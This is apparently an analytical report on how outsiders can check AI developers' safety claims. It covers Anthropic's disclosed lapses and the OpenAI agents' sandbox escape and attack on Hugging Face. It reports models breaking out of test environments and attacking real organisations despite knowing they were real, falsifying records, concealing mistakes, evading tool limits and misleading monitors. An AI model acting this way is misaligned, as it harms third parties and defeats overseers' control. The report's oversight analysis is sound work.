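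Outsiders can also track how commitments change. The Midas Project does so on a public dashboard, and its 2026 review reports that safety commitments consistently seem to give way when they conflict with releasing a model. Comparing two versions of a framework requires no inside access, so a weakened promise is much easier to document than a broken one. But the reviewer still has to judge which changes weaken a commitment. OpenAI plans to write its long-range autonomy condition into future versions of the Preparedness Framework. The company says this will clarify an existing promise, while the Midas Project thinks it will remove a safeguard that the framework used to require. The Midas Project is also an advocacy group that looks for violations, so its cases can't be used to estimate how often companies keep their commitments under pressure.

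### Safety statements as consumer deception

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can demand evidence that scorecards don't include. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and made similar demands of people at other AI companies, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

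The FTC is using its existing power over unfair and deceptive business practices. Under the agency's *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983), a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company intended to deceive. If a developer advertised a safeguard that was off, it may have misled customers, whether by mistake or on purpose.

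Consumer law covers statements in advertisements, blog posts and system cards, whether or not the company calls them part of its legal framework. But the agency would have to show that a safety claim mattered to customers, and many people who use a chatbot have never read a system card. Business customers who compare suppliers' security are more likely to have relied on such claims. Vague language is a problem here too, because it is hard to prove that a company had not "sufficiently minimized" a risk. Consumer law also does little about a dangerous practice if the company never misled customers about it.

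Compulsory evidence is most useful for finding out what people knew and when. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, an investigator could ask for every document that discussed long-range autonomy as a condition for the safeguards. OpenAI's explanation would be much more believable if staff had written down that interpretation months before they tested the model, but it would look like an excuse if the interpretation first appeared after somebody noticed the missing safeguards. For the later models, records of risk assessments would show whether OpenAI had assigned tiers without publishing them. Investigators can also question executives under oath, where lying carries a legal risk that a misleading blog post may not.

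A subpoena can't recover logs that a company never kept, and companies can resist subpoenas or delay their responses. Bonta complains that OpenAI answered California's subpoenas with public information, its own blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. If the dispute continues, a judge may have to decide how much the company must hand over.

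## Anthropic's disclosures of its own lapses

Most of what outsiders know about hidden lapses at AI developers comes from the developers themselves. Anthropic has been unusually forthcoming. When Anthropic published its second risk report in August 2026, The Next Web noted that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. A long list of admitted lapses could reflect unusual honesty or unusual carelessness, so it matters how Anthropic found each lapse and whether it could have concealed it.

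### Eleven months without a filter

The most serious lapse in the August report is the classifier failure on the contractors' human-feedback platforms. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms while the classifiers were off, and most could hold open-ended conversations instead of just rating a fixed set of answers. Outside vendors vetted these people, but Anthropic wrote that many vendors "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors". CB-1 is Anthropic's label for the threat from known chemical and biological weapons, which individuals or small groups with few resources might try to make.

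When a classifier detects a dangerous exchange, it normally blocks the exchange and records it for later review. The setting that caused the failure turned off both functions. If it had turned off only the blocking, dangerous exchanges would still have been recorded, and a reviewer could have noticed that the model had answered them. With both off, the records were empty, as they would have been if no contractor had asked a dangerous question.

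In its February risk report, published while the classifiers were off, Anthropic rated the risk from known weapons "very low but not negligible". It listed manual vetting of users exempt from the classifiers as one of its safeguards. The contractors were exempt in practice, but Anthropic had not vetted them and apparently did not know they were exempt.

To find out whether anyone had taken advantage, Anthropic had a model, Claude Sonnet 5, check every message that people had sent on the platforms in those eleven months for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, and 378 came from red-teaming exercises, in which testers deliberately try to get dangerous answers. Staff read all of the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly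 concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served either legitimate or harmful purposes.

This result is least convincing for the red-teaming transcripts. Anthropic conceded in a footnote that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Such a person would have asked dangerous questions as part of the job, and the search would have put their conversations among the 378. If four of those were genuine attempts to get help with a weapon, a random sample of 30 had only a 28% chance of including at least one. The staff would then have had to distinguish it from the work of honest testers, who ask much the same things. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the failure increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

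### Two ratings and a threshold

Anthropic nevertheless revised its assessment of February's risk to "low" because the February report had left out the platforms, through which someone could have reached an unfiltered model. Anthropic had no new evidence of harm. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, calls the revision a "quiet retroactive downgrade".

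Anthropic also raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", again because it trusted its own knowledge less. The company wrote that its arguments "likely still support" the old rating, but that recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain.

Anthropic also changed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in a way that is open to dispute. The threshold used to cover AI that can "significantly help" people who might make such weapons. It now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may give the relevant people significant help but says they do not meet the new threshold. The models might have met the old threshold. Because Anthropic published the change, anyone can compare the two wordings, so this is a disagreement about the rule and not a hidden lapse. thezvi argues that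 developers should honour a threshold even when they think a particular case should not count, because they are likely to find excuses when they are in a hurry to release a model.

### What an outsider could have noticed

The contractors were the outsiders best placed to notice the missing classifiers. A contractor could have asked the same dangerous question on the platform and in the public product and compared the results. But contractors had little reason to find a difference suspicious, since developers often switch off safeguards to test a model. The vendors knew how well they screened their staff, but they may not have known that Anthropic's safety case also depended on a classifier.

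A careful reader of the February report could have noticed that it did not discuss the platforms, and could have asked Anthropic to list every channel through which people reach its models and confirm that the classifiers ran on each. An outsider could not have detected the failure directly, but this request might have led Anthropic to detect it.

In April 2026, an outsider's tip led Anthropic to discover another lapse on the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential that lets software use a model directly, and had used models outside their assigned work. The route was open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without blocking by biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. Others could see and report this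 lapse because it involved people doing something forbidden, whereas the classifier failure could continue without anyone doing anything unusual.

### A Claude model reviews the draft

Before publishing the August report, Anthropic gave an instance of Claude Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and code. It asked the model whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or redacted too much of what the company knew. The review took 24 minutes and covered the section on misalignment. It began by noting the model's conflict of interest, then described the section as candid and largely faithful.

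It also made three criticisms, which Anthropic published. One part of the section was "more reassuring than the full record supports". A mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, which let some tests leak into the training data. A model trained on its own tests may do well on them without being safer. And Anthropic had completely redacted an incident that Claude considered among the most informative about the model's alignment, when it could have published an abstract version. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and wrote that with more time it would have been worth addressing the first two in more detail, but it published the report without doing so.

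Claude also disclosed that the decision to raise the misalignment rating "was genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. Readers would not normally learn this from a company's own report. The disclosure also illustrates what a model can do as a reviewer. It can read far more internal messages in half an hour than a human reviewer could, and compare them with the draft.

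But Anthropic trained the reviewer, wrote its instructions, chose what it could read and decided whether to publish its comments. The reviewer, Mythos 5, was also one of the section's two main subjects. If it were hiding dangerous aims, it would have a reason to hide them in its review too. In later research, Anthropic questioned Mythos 5 about an attack the model had carried out during a test, and it was more likely to admit possible harm if told that no outside observer would see its answers. A model with this tendency may be gentler in a review that it expects the public to read.

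The model also cannot find an error that left no trace in the records. No Slack message would have mentioned the missing classifiers while nobody knew about them. A model with access to the code might have found the misplaced setting, but only if someone had asked it to check each safeguard and not just the draft. Anthropic could measure how well the model reviews drafts by removing known incidents from a draft and counting how many of the omissions it flags.

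METR's staff, the most independent reviewers, had access to less material. They examined the same section using only Anthropic's internal version of the report, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

### The search that OpenAI prompted

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that the models that attacked Hugging Face had broken out of a test environment. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own cybersecurity tests for anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. By July 24 the company had found three incidents across six runs.

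In each case, Anthropic had asked a model to break into a fictional target, and the model attacked a real organisation. The prompts said there was no internet access, but there was, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which had built the tests.

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It took login credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs its written reasoning recognised that the system was real, but it carried on.
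- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public registry of Python software. Fifteen real systems installed the package in about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used its credentials to get further in.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

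Anthropic reached two of the three organisations before publishing, and neither had noticed the break-in, so victims' own logs are of little use as evidence unless someone reads them.

Anthropic searched 141,006 runs because Claude could have had unintended internet access in them, but Mowshowitz took the figure to mean that Claude had such access that many times. His doubts about Anthropic's monitoring are still valid, and Anthropic largely concedes the point in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The company had monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but it generally only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards, and it had neglected tests run by outside partners most of all. Anthropic now knows of seven runs with break-ins, and sampling is a poor way to find events that rare. A random 1% sample would have had about a 7% chance of including at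 least one of the seven, and a 10% sample about a 52% chance.

### Corrections in September and October

In September Anthropic reported a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into a real system in January 2026. The July search had missed it because the AI agent Anthropic used to find the relevant transcripts overlooked a set from runs that also had internet access. Staff found those transcripts in August while gathering material for METR's investigation. Before this disclosure, the Office of Rep. Casar had asked Anthropic whether it could affirm that the first three incidents were the only ones.

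Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and picked out 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents but no others as serious. This gives some reassurance, but not much, because a search that caught only 70% of such incidents would still find all four 24% of the time. When Anthropic tried out its new monitors on the Mythos 5 attack, one kind did not flag it because the model's written claims to be in a simulation misled the monitor. A Claude model reviewing transcripts might make the same mistake.

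The September report also made the incidents look worse. In July, Anthropic had written that Opus 4.7 reached a company's database. In September it added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. It also partly withdrew its July explanation, which was that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure because the models appeared to believe that the real systems were part of a simulation.

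Researchers then reran Mythos 5 from points midway through its attack, after editing the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the internet was real did not meaningfully change what it did, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the model was reckless and interpreted evidence in a way that let it continue. The company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

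On October 9 Anthropic published further cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal and did not name the organisations, partly at their request. According to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a false tip about a homicide, and Anthropic has since restricted some kinds of internet access during testing.

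| Lapse | When it happened | What led to its discovery | Time until discovery | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers off on contractors' platforms | From May 2025 | Not disclosed | About 11 months | August 14 |
| Contractors' use of an API key | Spring 2026 | Outside tip | Several weeks | August 14 |
| Break-in by an early Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | Preparation for METR's investigation | About 7 months | September 9 |
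| Three other break-ins | From April 2026 | OpenAI's disclosure | Up to 3 or 4 months | July 30 |

At least three of these four discoveries began with somebody outside Anthropic. The company disclosed the first three break-ins six days after finding them, but later had to correct the number of incidents and the explanation. It disclosed the classifier failure about four months after fixing it, by which time it had finished searching the transcripts. A developer could avoid choosing between speed and accuracy by publishing a short notice of the facts within days and explaining them later.

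Anthropic disclosed other problems with its training at the end of August. It had accidentally trained some models on their chain of thought, which it tries to avoid because this could teach a model to hide its real reasoning. In April it paused changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks or opportunities to cheat. Automated monitors had caught some flawed environments earlier, but human reviewers had dismissed the warnings as false alarms.

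### Why silence should look bad

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each explained why a seller might disclose unflattering facts even if no law requires it. A game that Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin later used in an experiment illustrates their argument. A sender sees a secret number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and can show it to a receiver or stay silent, but can't lie. The receiver then guesses the number and earns more for a more accurate guess, while the sender earns more for a higher one.

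If all senders stayed silent, the best guess would be the average, 3. Senders with a 4 or 5 would do better to show their number. Once they do, silence can only mean 1, 2 or 3, so the best guess falls to 2, and senders with a 3 start showing theirs too. That leaves 1 and 2, with an average of 1.5, so senders with a 2 also disclose. Only senders with a 1 have nothing to gain, and receivers should treat silence as a 1. Economists call this unravelling.

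The argument applies quite well to the incident that Anthropic redacted, because readers know that the company has the information. If embarrassment were the only reason to redact, readers should assume the worst. But a company may also withhold fairly harmless information because publishing it could help attackers or expose a third party. Those reasons are less convincing here because Claude thought Anthropic could have published an abstract version.

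### When the company may not know

In 1985 Ronald Dye showed that unravelling stops if the sender may have no evidence. A sender with unfavourable evidence can then stay silent and be mistaken for one who has none.

Suppose that only half of senders see their number, and that receivers can't tell which. Out of 100 senders, 50 don't know their number and have to stay silent, and their numbers average 3. Of the 50 who know, the 10 with a 1 and the 10 with a 2 also stay silent. The average among all 70 silent senders is (150 + 10 + 20)/70, or about 2.6, so a sender with a 2 gains by hiding it. If 90% of senders see their number, the only informed senders who stay silent are those with a 1. The average among silent senders falls to about 1.7, so senders with a 2 do better to disclose. Receivers therefore infer a lower number from silence when they have more reason to think that the sender knows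 it.

Before July 2026, Anthropic said nothing about break-ins during its tests because it did not know of any. An outsider who assumed that it was hiding something would have been wrong, although the break-ins were real. Dye's model treats ignorance as chance, but an AI developer partly chooses how much it knows. It can keep fewer logs or review fewer transcripts, and then truthfully say that it is aware of no incidents. California's reporting deadline does not prevent this, because it starts only when the developer discovers an incident.

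Good news is also harder to disclose than in the game. A sender with a 5 can show the number, but a developer with no lapses can only describe how thoroughly it looked for them. Careful developers may therefore be unable to prove that they are careful, in which case unravelling never starts, because its first step is for the best senders to come forward.

### How people read silence in an experiment

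In an experiment Jin, Luca and Martin published in 2021, senders did know their numbers. They tended to disclose high numbers and withhold low ones, as the theory predicts for the early steps, but unravelling was incomplete. When senders stayed silent, receivers guessed too high on average, so withholding a low number could benefit the sender. Senders expected these high guesses, and were accurate on average. Receivers became more sceptical only when they repeatedly learned the true number after guessing.

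People who judge AI developers rarely get such feedback, because they seldom find out what a developer's silence concealed. The August report was an exception, because it disclosed a serious failure involving the contractors' platforms, which the February report had not mentioned. Anthropic had not known about the failure at the time. Some of the leniency that was a mistake in the laboratory may be reasonable toward a developer that has not looked for lapses, but it then matters why the developer has not looked.

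### Two readings of a company that reports more lapses

The main evidence for a charitable reading of Anthropic's disclosures is its report of the classifier failure. No victim had complained, the classifier had kept no records of the failure, and Anthropic found no misuse. The company could plausibly have fixed the setting and said nothing, although some employees would have known. Instead it disclosed the failure, which contradicted its February report and made its earlier risk rating look too low. It says it did so partly to prompt other developers to check for the same problem. Anthropic also published Claude's complaint about a redaction, which is further evidence of candour because readers would otherwise have known much less about what was missing.

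The other disclosures deserve less credit because the events were more likely to come out anyway. Once Anthropic had told the government agencies and the victims, it could no longer count on keeping the break-ins secret. A tipster already knew about the API key, and OpenAI's disclosure had led people to ask whether other developers had similar incidents. An outsider should therefore treat these events more like incidents that others would have discovered, which are evidence of weak controls even if a company admits them promptly.

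A sceptic could argue that Anthropic reports more lapses partly because it has more. In August it admitted that by the spring it had been producing training environments faster than its systems could check them, and it took months to notice that its models had attacked real companies. The disclosures are also selective. Anthropic itself assessed the harm in each case, usually judging it to be small, and it benefits from a reputation for honesty among customers and regulators. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, can request an external review of a risk report but had not requested one for the August report.

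Both readings could be largely true, since a company can be honest about the lapses it finds and still be bad at finding them. The classifier failure and the misconfigured tests look like errors Anthropic was unaware of, and the published evidence does not suggest that it concealed either. An outsider might therefore trust Anthropic's account of a lapse more than its assurance that a safeguard is working. The redacted incident is harder to judge, because the only published opinion on whether Anthropic could have disclosed more comes from its own model.

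A rival that has reported fewer lapses may be safer, less candid or less thorough in looking for them. A developer's silence has become more suspicious since July, when Anthropic publicly urged other developers to search their tests and found its own first incidents within two days. Developers can no longer easily claim that they had no reason to look or that looking would take too long. In Dye's model, outsiders should now think it more likely that a silent developer either knows how many lapses it has had or has avoided finding out.

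A rival developer that searched and found nothing could publish how many runs it checked, which ones it left out and how the search worked. It could also plant artificial incidents among the transcripts beforehand and report how many the search caught. A clean result would be fairly good evidence if the search caught 19 out of 20 planted incidents, but if it caught only eight, the developer would need a better search.

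## The OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, noticed when AI agents broke into its systems in July 2026, whereas the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed its models' break-ins. Hugging Face told the public on July 16, and four days later OpenAI found evidence that the agents were its own. In this case, an outcome signal reached outsiders before the developer knew it had anything to disclose.

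### From the break-in to the admission

OpenAI had been using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. In the test, a model has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code. Two of the models took part in the attack: GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells, and a research model that only a few staff used. The models ran as agents in sandboxes, isolated computing environments with no direct internet access. They got out through flaws in a service that supplied them with software packages, and attacked Hugging Face to look for material about the test. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report of August 26.

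| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training reach the internet without permission. An OpenAI team notices some of this. |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert about activity in the research network. On-call staff advise that the test need not stop. |
| July 5 | After an outage, responders find an administrator-level break-in to the package service. They rebuild it, and hacking tests resume on July 7. |
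| July 8 | Agents get back onto the internet. |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems and download four private code repositories. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the break-in. |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether its own data is affected. |
| July 19 | A monitoring tool raises an alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI's network. OpenAI starts to shut down the tests but sees no link to Hugging Face. |
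| July 20 | OpenAI finds evidence of the link and informs Hugging Face. |
| July 21 | OpenAI publicly admits that its models carried out the attack. |

Hugging Face stopped the intrusion by itself and contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised it was involved, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Hugging Face's forensic analysis covered about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, so outsiders could compare OpenAI's account with records that OpenAI did not control. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that Hugging Face's report included code and evidence from its systems, while OpenAI's was almost entirely text.

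OpenAI connected its agents to Hugging Face on July 20, when its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company. They warned Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials after its own investigation. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in that investigation, so it could probably have traced the attack to OpenAI without help. OpenAI deserves some credit for admitting its role within a day, but less than if nobody else had held the evidence. To an outsider weighing the evidence, the attack is much closer to an incident that others would have discovered anyway than to a voluntary self-report.

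OpenAI might still have found out about the attack by itself. Its own tool raised the alert on July 19, and the stored credentials would have pointed to Hugging Face even if Hugging Face had noticed nothing. But OpenAI could then have chosen how much to tell the public.

### What OpenAI said about its safeguards

OpenAI (2026) wrote in its July 21 announcement that its tests ran in a "highly isolated environment" and that its security team had discovered the activity internally. Both statements look incomplete in light of the technical report. Agents had already reached the internet through the same package service in May. After responders rebuilt the service in July, agents regained internet access within about a day of the tests resuming. OpenAI discovered the activity six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended, starting from an alert about something else.

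OpenAI had called its July findings preliminary, so these gaps may only reflect how little it knew by then. Anthropic's first account of its own break-ins needed corrections too. For five weeks, though, the public had only partial accounts. Three days after the admission, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI was promising a technical report but had given no date, and that its president, Greg Brockman, had dodged journalists' questions about the incident.

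In its July announcement, OpenAI said it had deliberately left off the safeguards that its commercial models have, because a model that refuses to hack can't show how well it hacks. OpenAI also had automated monitors that read a model's chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour, and it used them on many training runs and on most of its internal coding work. But in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it admitted that these monitors "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". The need to test hacking ability doesn't explain this, since a developer can monitor a model without stopping it from doing the test.

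OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The lapse differs from Anthropic's classifier failure because Anthropic thought its classifiers were on, whereas OpenAI seems to have decided where its monitors were worth running and misjudged the risk of leaving out these tests.

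Outsiders would have seen little difference between the two lapses. OpenAI's statements in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card about monitoring internal use of its coding tool could be accurate without giving readers any information about hacking tests.

OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That result is partly due to hindsight, because OpenAI tuned its monitoring during the investigation to catch the kinds of behaviour that had occurred in the incident. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and on June 27 the staff who received one let the test continue. OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

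The June alert is the most awkward of the early signs for OpenAI, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) featured it prominently. How badly it reflects on OpenAI depends on how many similar alerts its staff were receiving, which OpenAI has not published. That number matters because people looking back from a disaster notice the alerts that preceded it but don't see the ones that came to nothing. If the tool raised dozens of alerts a day and nearly all were harmless, even a careful team might have let this one pass. If it raised one a month, letting it pass is much harder to excuse.

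### Whether OpenAI broke a rule

During the incident, OpenAI's sandbox failed, its monitors were not running where they were needed, and early warnings did not reach the people who could have acted on them. It is less clear whether any of this broke a rule, because several of the relevant rules did not plainly cover internal tests.

California did not require OpenAI to report the attack. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the state's Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" under SB 53, Mission Local reported. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the attack fell outside the reporting rule because it caused no death, injury or catastrophic harm,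 and because the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

The second reason is debatable. The law exempts tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, but OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking. Snow gave his view 16 days before the detailed reports on the agents' behaviour came out, so the office may have had little evidence of whether any deception was serious enough to count.

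A similar dispute concerns OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework. In July, Nathan Calvin of Encode and Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project told Fortune (2026) that the research model appeared to have reached the framework's "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. Johnston pointed out that it had worked independently over a weekend and combined several previously unknown software flaws. Calvin asked whether OpenAI would put Critical-level safeguards in place before going further. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's specific questions about the models.

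Even if Calvin and Johnston are right about the model's ability, OpenAI could reply that it ran the test to find out what the model could do. A rule that takes effect when a model reaches a certain capability level is hard to apply to the test that first shows the model has reached that level. A developer can avoid this problem by treating a model as dangerous until tests show otherwise, at least when deciding how securely to run those tests. OpenAI took a similar approach to GPT-5.3-Codex's cybersecurity rating in February.

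It is unclear whether the safeguards for large-scale internal deployment, which were at issue in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, applied to the research model. OpenAI says a small number of its staff used the model for internal research, but about 700 agents took part in the attack. Whether that is large-scale depends on whether one counts people or agents. OpenAI could also argue that testing a model isn't deploying it.

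These gaps limit what the attack can show about compliance. If a framework has no rule about monitoring tests, a developer that follows it is about as likely to suffer such an attack as one that ignores it. The attack is much better evidence about whether OpenAI's precautions were adequate, and it makes any general assurance from the company that its models are under control less credible.

OpenAI's new rules require chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. If another attack occurred with the monitors off, outsiders could point to a specific promise that OpenAI had broken. According to The Next Web, the new monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs, so OpenAI will have a reason to cut back on it once public attention moves on. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that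 the company is also rewriting its Preparedness Framework. In July, OpenAI had dissolved the preparedness team, which was responsible for the framework.

### Six days inside OpenAI

At the end of July, OpenAI agreed to let outsiders investigate how the agents had behaved. Two METR staff members, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, did the work with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI did not pay for the investigation but gave the investigators free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000.

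OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions:

- which models took part
- what instructions they had received
- what they did, and in what order
- how they reasoned
- whether they tried to conceal their actions
- whether they worked together
- whether the test itself contributed to their behaviour

OpenAI added the last question, while the others resemble ones that METR had already proposed for such investigations. The agreed period ran from June 26 to July 13, which excluded the early signs in May and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. Nearly all the transcripts dated from July 7 or later.

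Shortly before the investigation began, METR published a proposal for what a full inquiry into an AI incident needs. The Decoder's summary of that proposal can be compared with what the investigators got.

| What METR says a full inquiry needs | What OpenAI provided |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model that did most of the attacking |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | About 1,300 transcripts, which OpenAI attested were unredacted |
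| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of training data for similar behaviour | Nothing, since the origin of the behaviour in training was out of scope |
| Weeks or months | Six days on site, in three visits |

The investigators could not use the main model, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either, because it had locked the model away after the attack. The investigators also had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure and had to ask for each dataset. They had to take OpenAI's word on some points, such as whether anything important had happened between June 26 and July 6.

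Many transcripts were far too long for the three investigators to read in the time they had, so they delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, although that model had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes, once missing a large amount of data, and the investigators suspected that it described the agents' conduct too charitably. They saw no sign that it was lying to them but were not confident they would have noticed.

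Agents had also falsified some of the records, so logs from an incident like this need corroboration from another source. The investigators checked the completeness of their dataset with a method that could be useful in other reviews. They took 100 random messages that agents had sent each other and searched the transcripts for the agent that wrote each one. From the matches, they estimated that the agents in their dataset had sent well over 95% of the relevant messages. A reviewer with only one set of records can't do this check.

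### Whether the investigation was independent

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the investigators' report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. It also limited the report to 30 verbatim extracts from the models' reasoning, although the investigators' private report to OpenAI had included more than 100. Some critics concluded that the investigation was not independent in any ordinary sense, because OpenAI had agreed on the questions, supplied the evidence and could edit the report. They also argued that METR and Redwood depend on OpenAI's goodwill for access to future incidents, while OpenAI gets good publicity for inviting them.

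The investigators conceded part of this in a footnote. They wrote that they knew they risked discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this had affected some of their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. But they stood by their conclusions, and stated at the top of the report that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to those conclusions except what they noted in the text. This is more reassuring than silence, but readers have to trust the investigators on it.

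METR argues that the arrangement set an "excellent precedent". OpenAI let outsiders in while its own investigation was still going on, and its staff answered questions during an unusually busy period. Only one visit was planned, but when the investigators wrote in their drafts that the data was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them much more. The terms were also better than those of an earlier review, for which METR had to submit its post to OpenAI for approval (METR, 2025). Platformer pointed out that OpenAI did not have to make so much detail public.

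Both sides have a point, but the scope matters more than the redactions for judging compliance. None of the seven questions covered what OpenAI's staff knew, and the terms expressly excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and of its own investigation. Calvin told Mission Local that the researchers had done a good job, but that their report "did not really talk at all about OpenAI's organizational failures". An investigator with complete editorial freedom would also have missed those failures if limited to the same questions, much as California's honest laboratory could not catch Volkswagen with the standard test. The public still has little information about who saw the warnings and why the tests went on except OpenAI's own account, which the investigators did not see before publication and did not check.

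### The attorneys general ask for records

On August 3, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and the attorneys general of 14 other states wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asking the company to preserve eleven categories of records. These include records of how OpenAI became aware of the attack, any earlier break-ins by its models, and any concerns or recommendations about extra safeguards for testing. Such records could show whether anyone knew of a danger and kept quiet, which the outside investigators had no mandate to find out.

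The attorneys general warned that OpenAI could face court sanctions if it failed to preserve the material and a lawsuit followed. They also demanded that it not punish employees for protected whistleblowing. But they were relying on press reports and OpenAI's public statements, and their letter did not compel OpenAI to hand over anything, unlike the subpoena California issued almost two months later. An early request to preserve records is still useful because a later subpoena can't recover what a company has already deleted.

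They also asked OpenAI to stop testing its models' advanced hacking abilities until it could show that the tests were safe. Stopping would reduce the risk of another escape, but OpenAI uses these tests to decide which safeguards a model needs before release. A long halt could leave OpenAI and the public knowing less about how dangerous its models are. Requiring better containment and monitoring for the tests would avoid that loss of knowledge.

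### Six more incidents and a promise to report

OpenAI wrote on July 28 that it had found no other activity as severe as the attack on Hugging Face, though it mentioned a few cases in which its models had used exposed credentials on other services. On September 4, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective published evidence that AI agents had filled a dormant German software wiki with about 17,000 posts. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed this episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

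The July statement may still have been accurate, since filling an abandoned wiki is less serious than breaking into a company's production systems. Establishing concealment would require knowing when OpenAI learned of the posts and who decided not to publish. Either way, outsiders had again told the public first. People judging OpenAI's later disclosures should allow for incidents that left no traces on a public website.

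OpenAI disclosed six more incidents on September 16 (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*). In these incidents, its models concealed mistakes, looked for credentials they had no permission to use, uploaded files to public websites and communicated between training environments that should have been separate. One model invented earnings data that it could not find. The earliest incident dated from the previous October, about eleven months before the disclosure. As with Anthropic's search of its own test runs, the list of incidents grew partly because the company searched more thoroughly.

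At the same time, OpenAI introduced a procedure for reporting such behaviour. Any employee can flag a suspected case to the safety and alignment teams, which assign it to one of three tracks. OpenAI promises to publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, and within twelve if it needs a minor investigation. Cases that need a larger investigation will take longer. Employees who think OpenAI should disclose an incident but are overruled can appeal to senior leadership.

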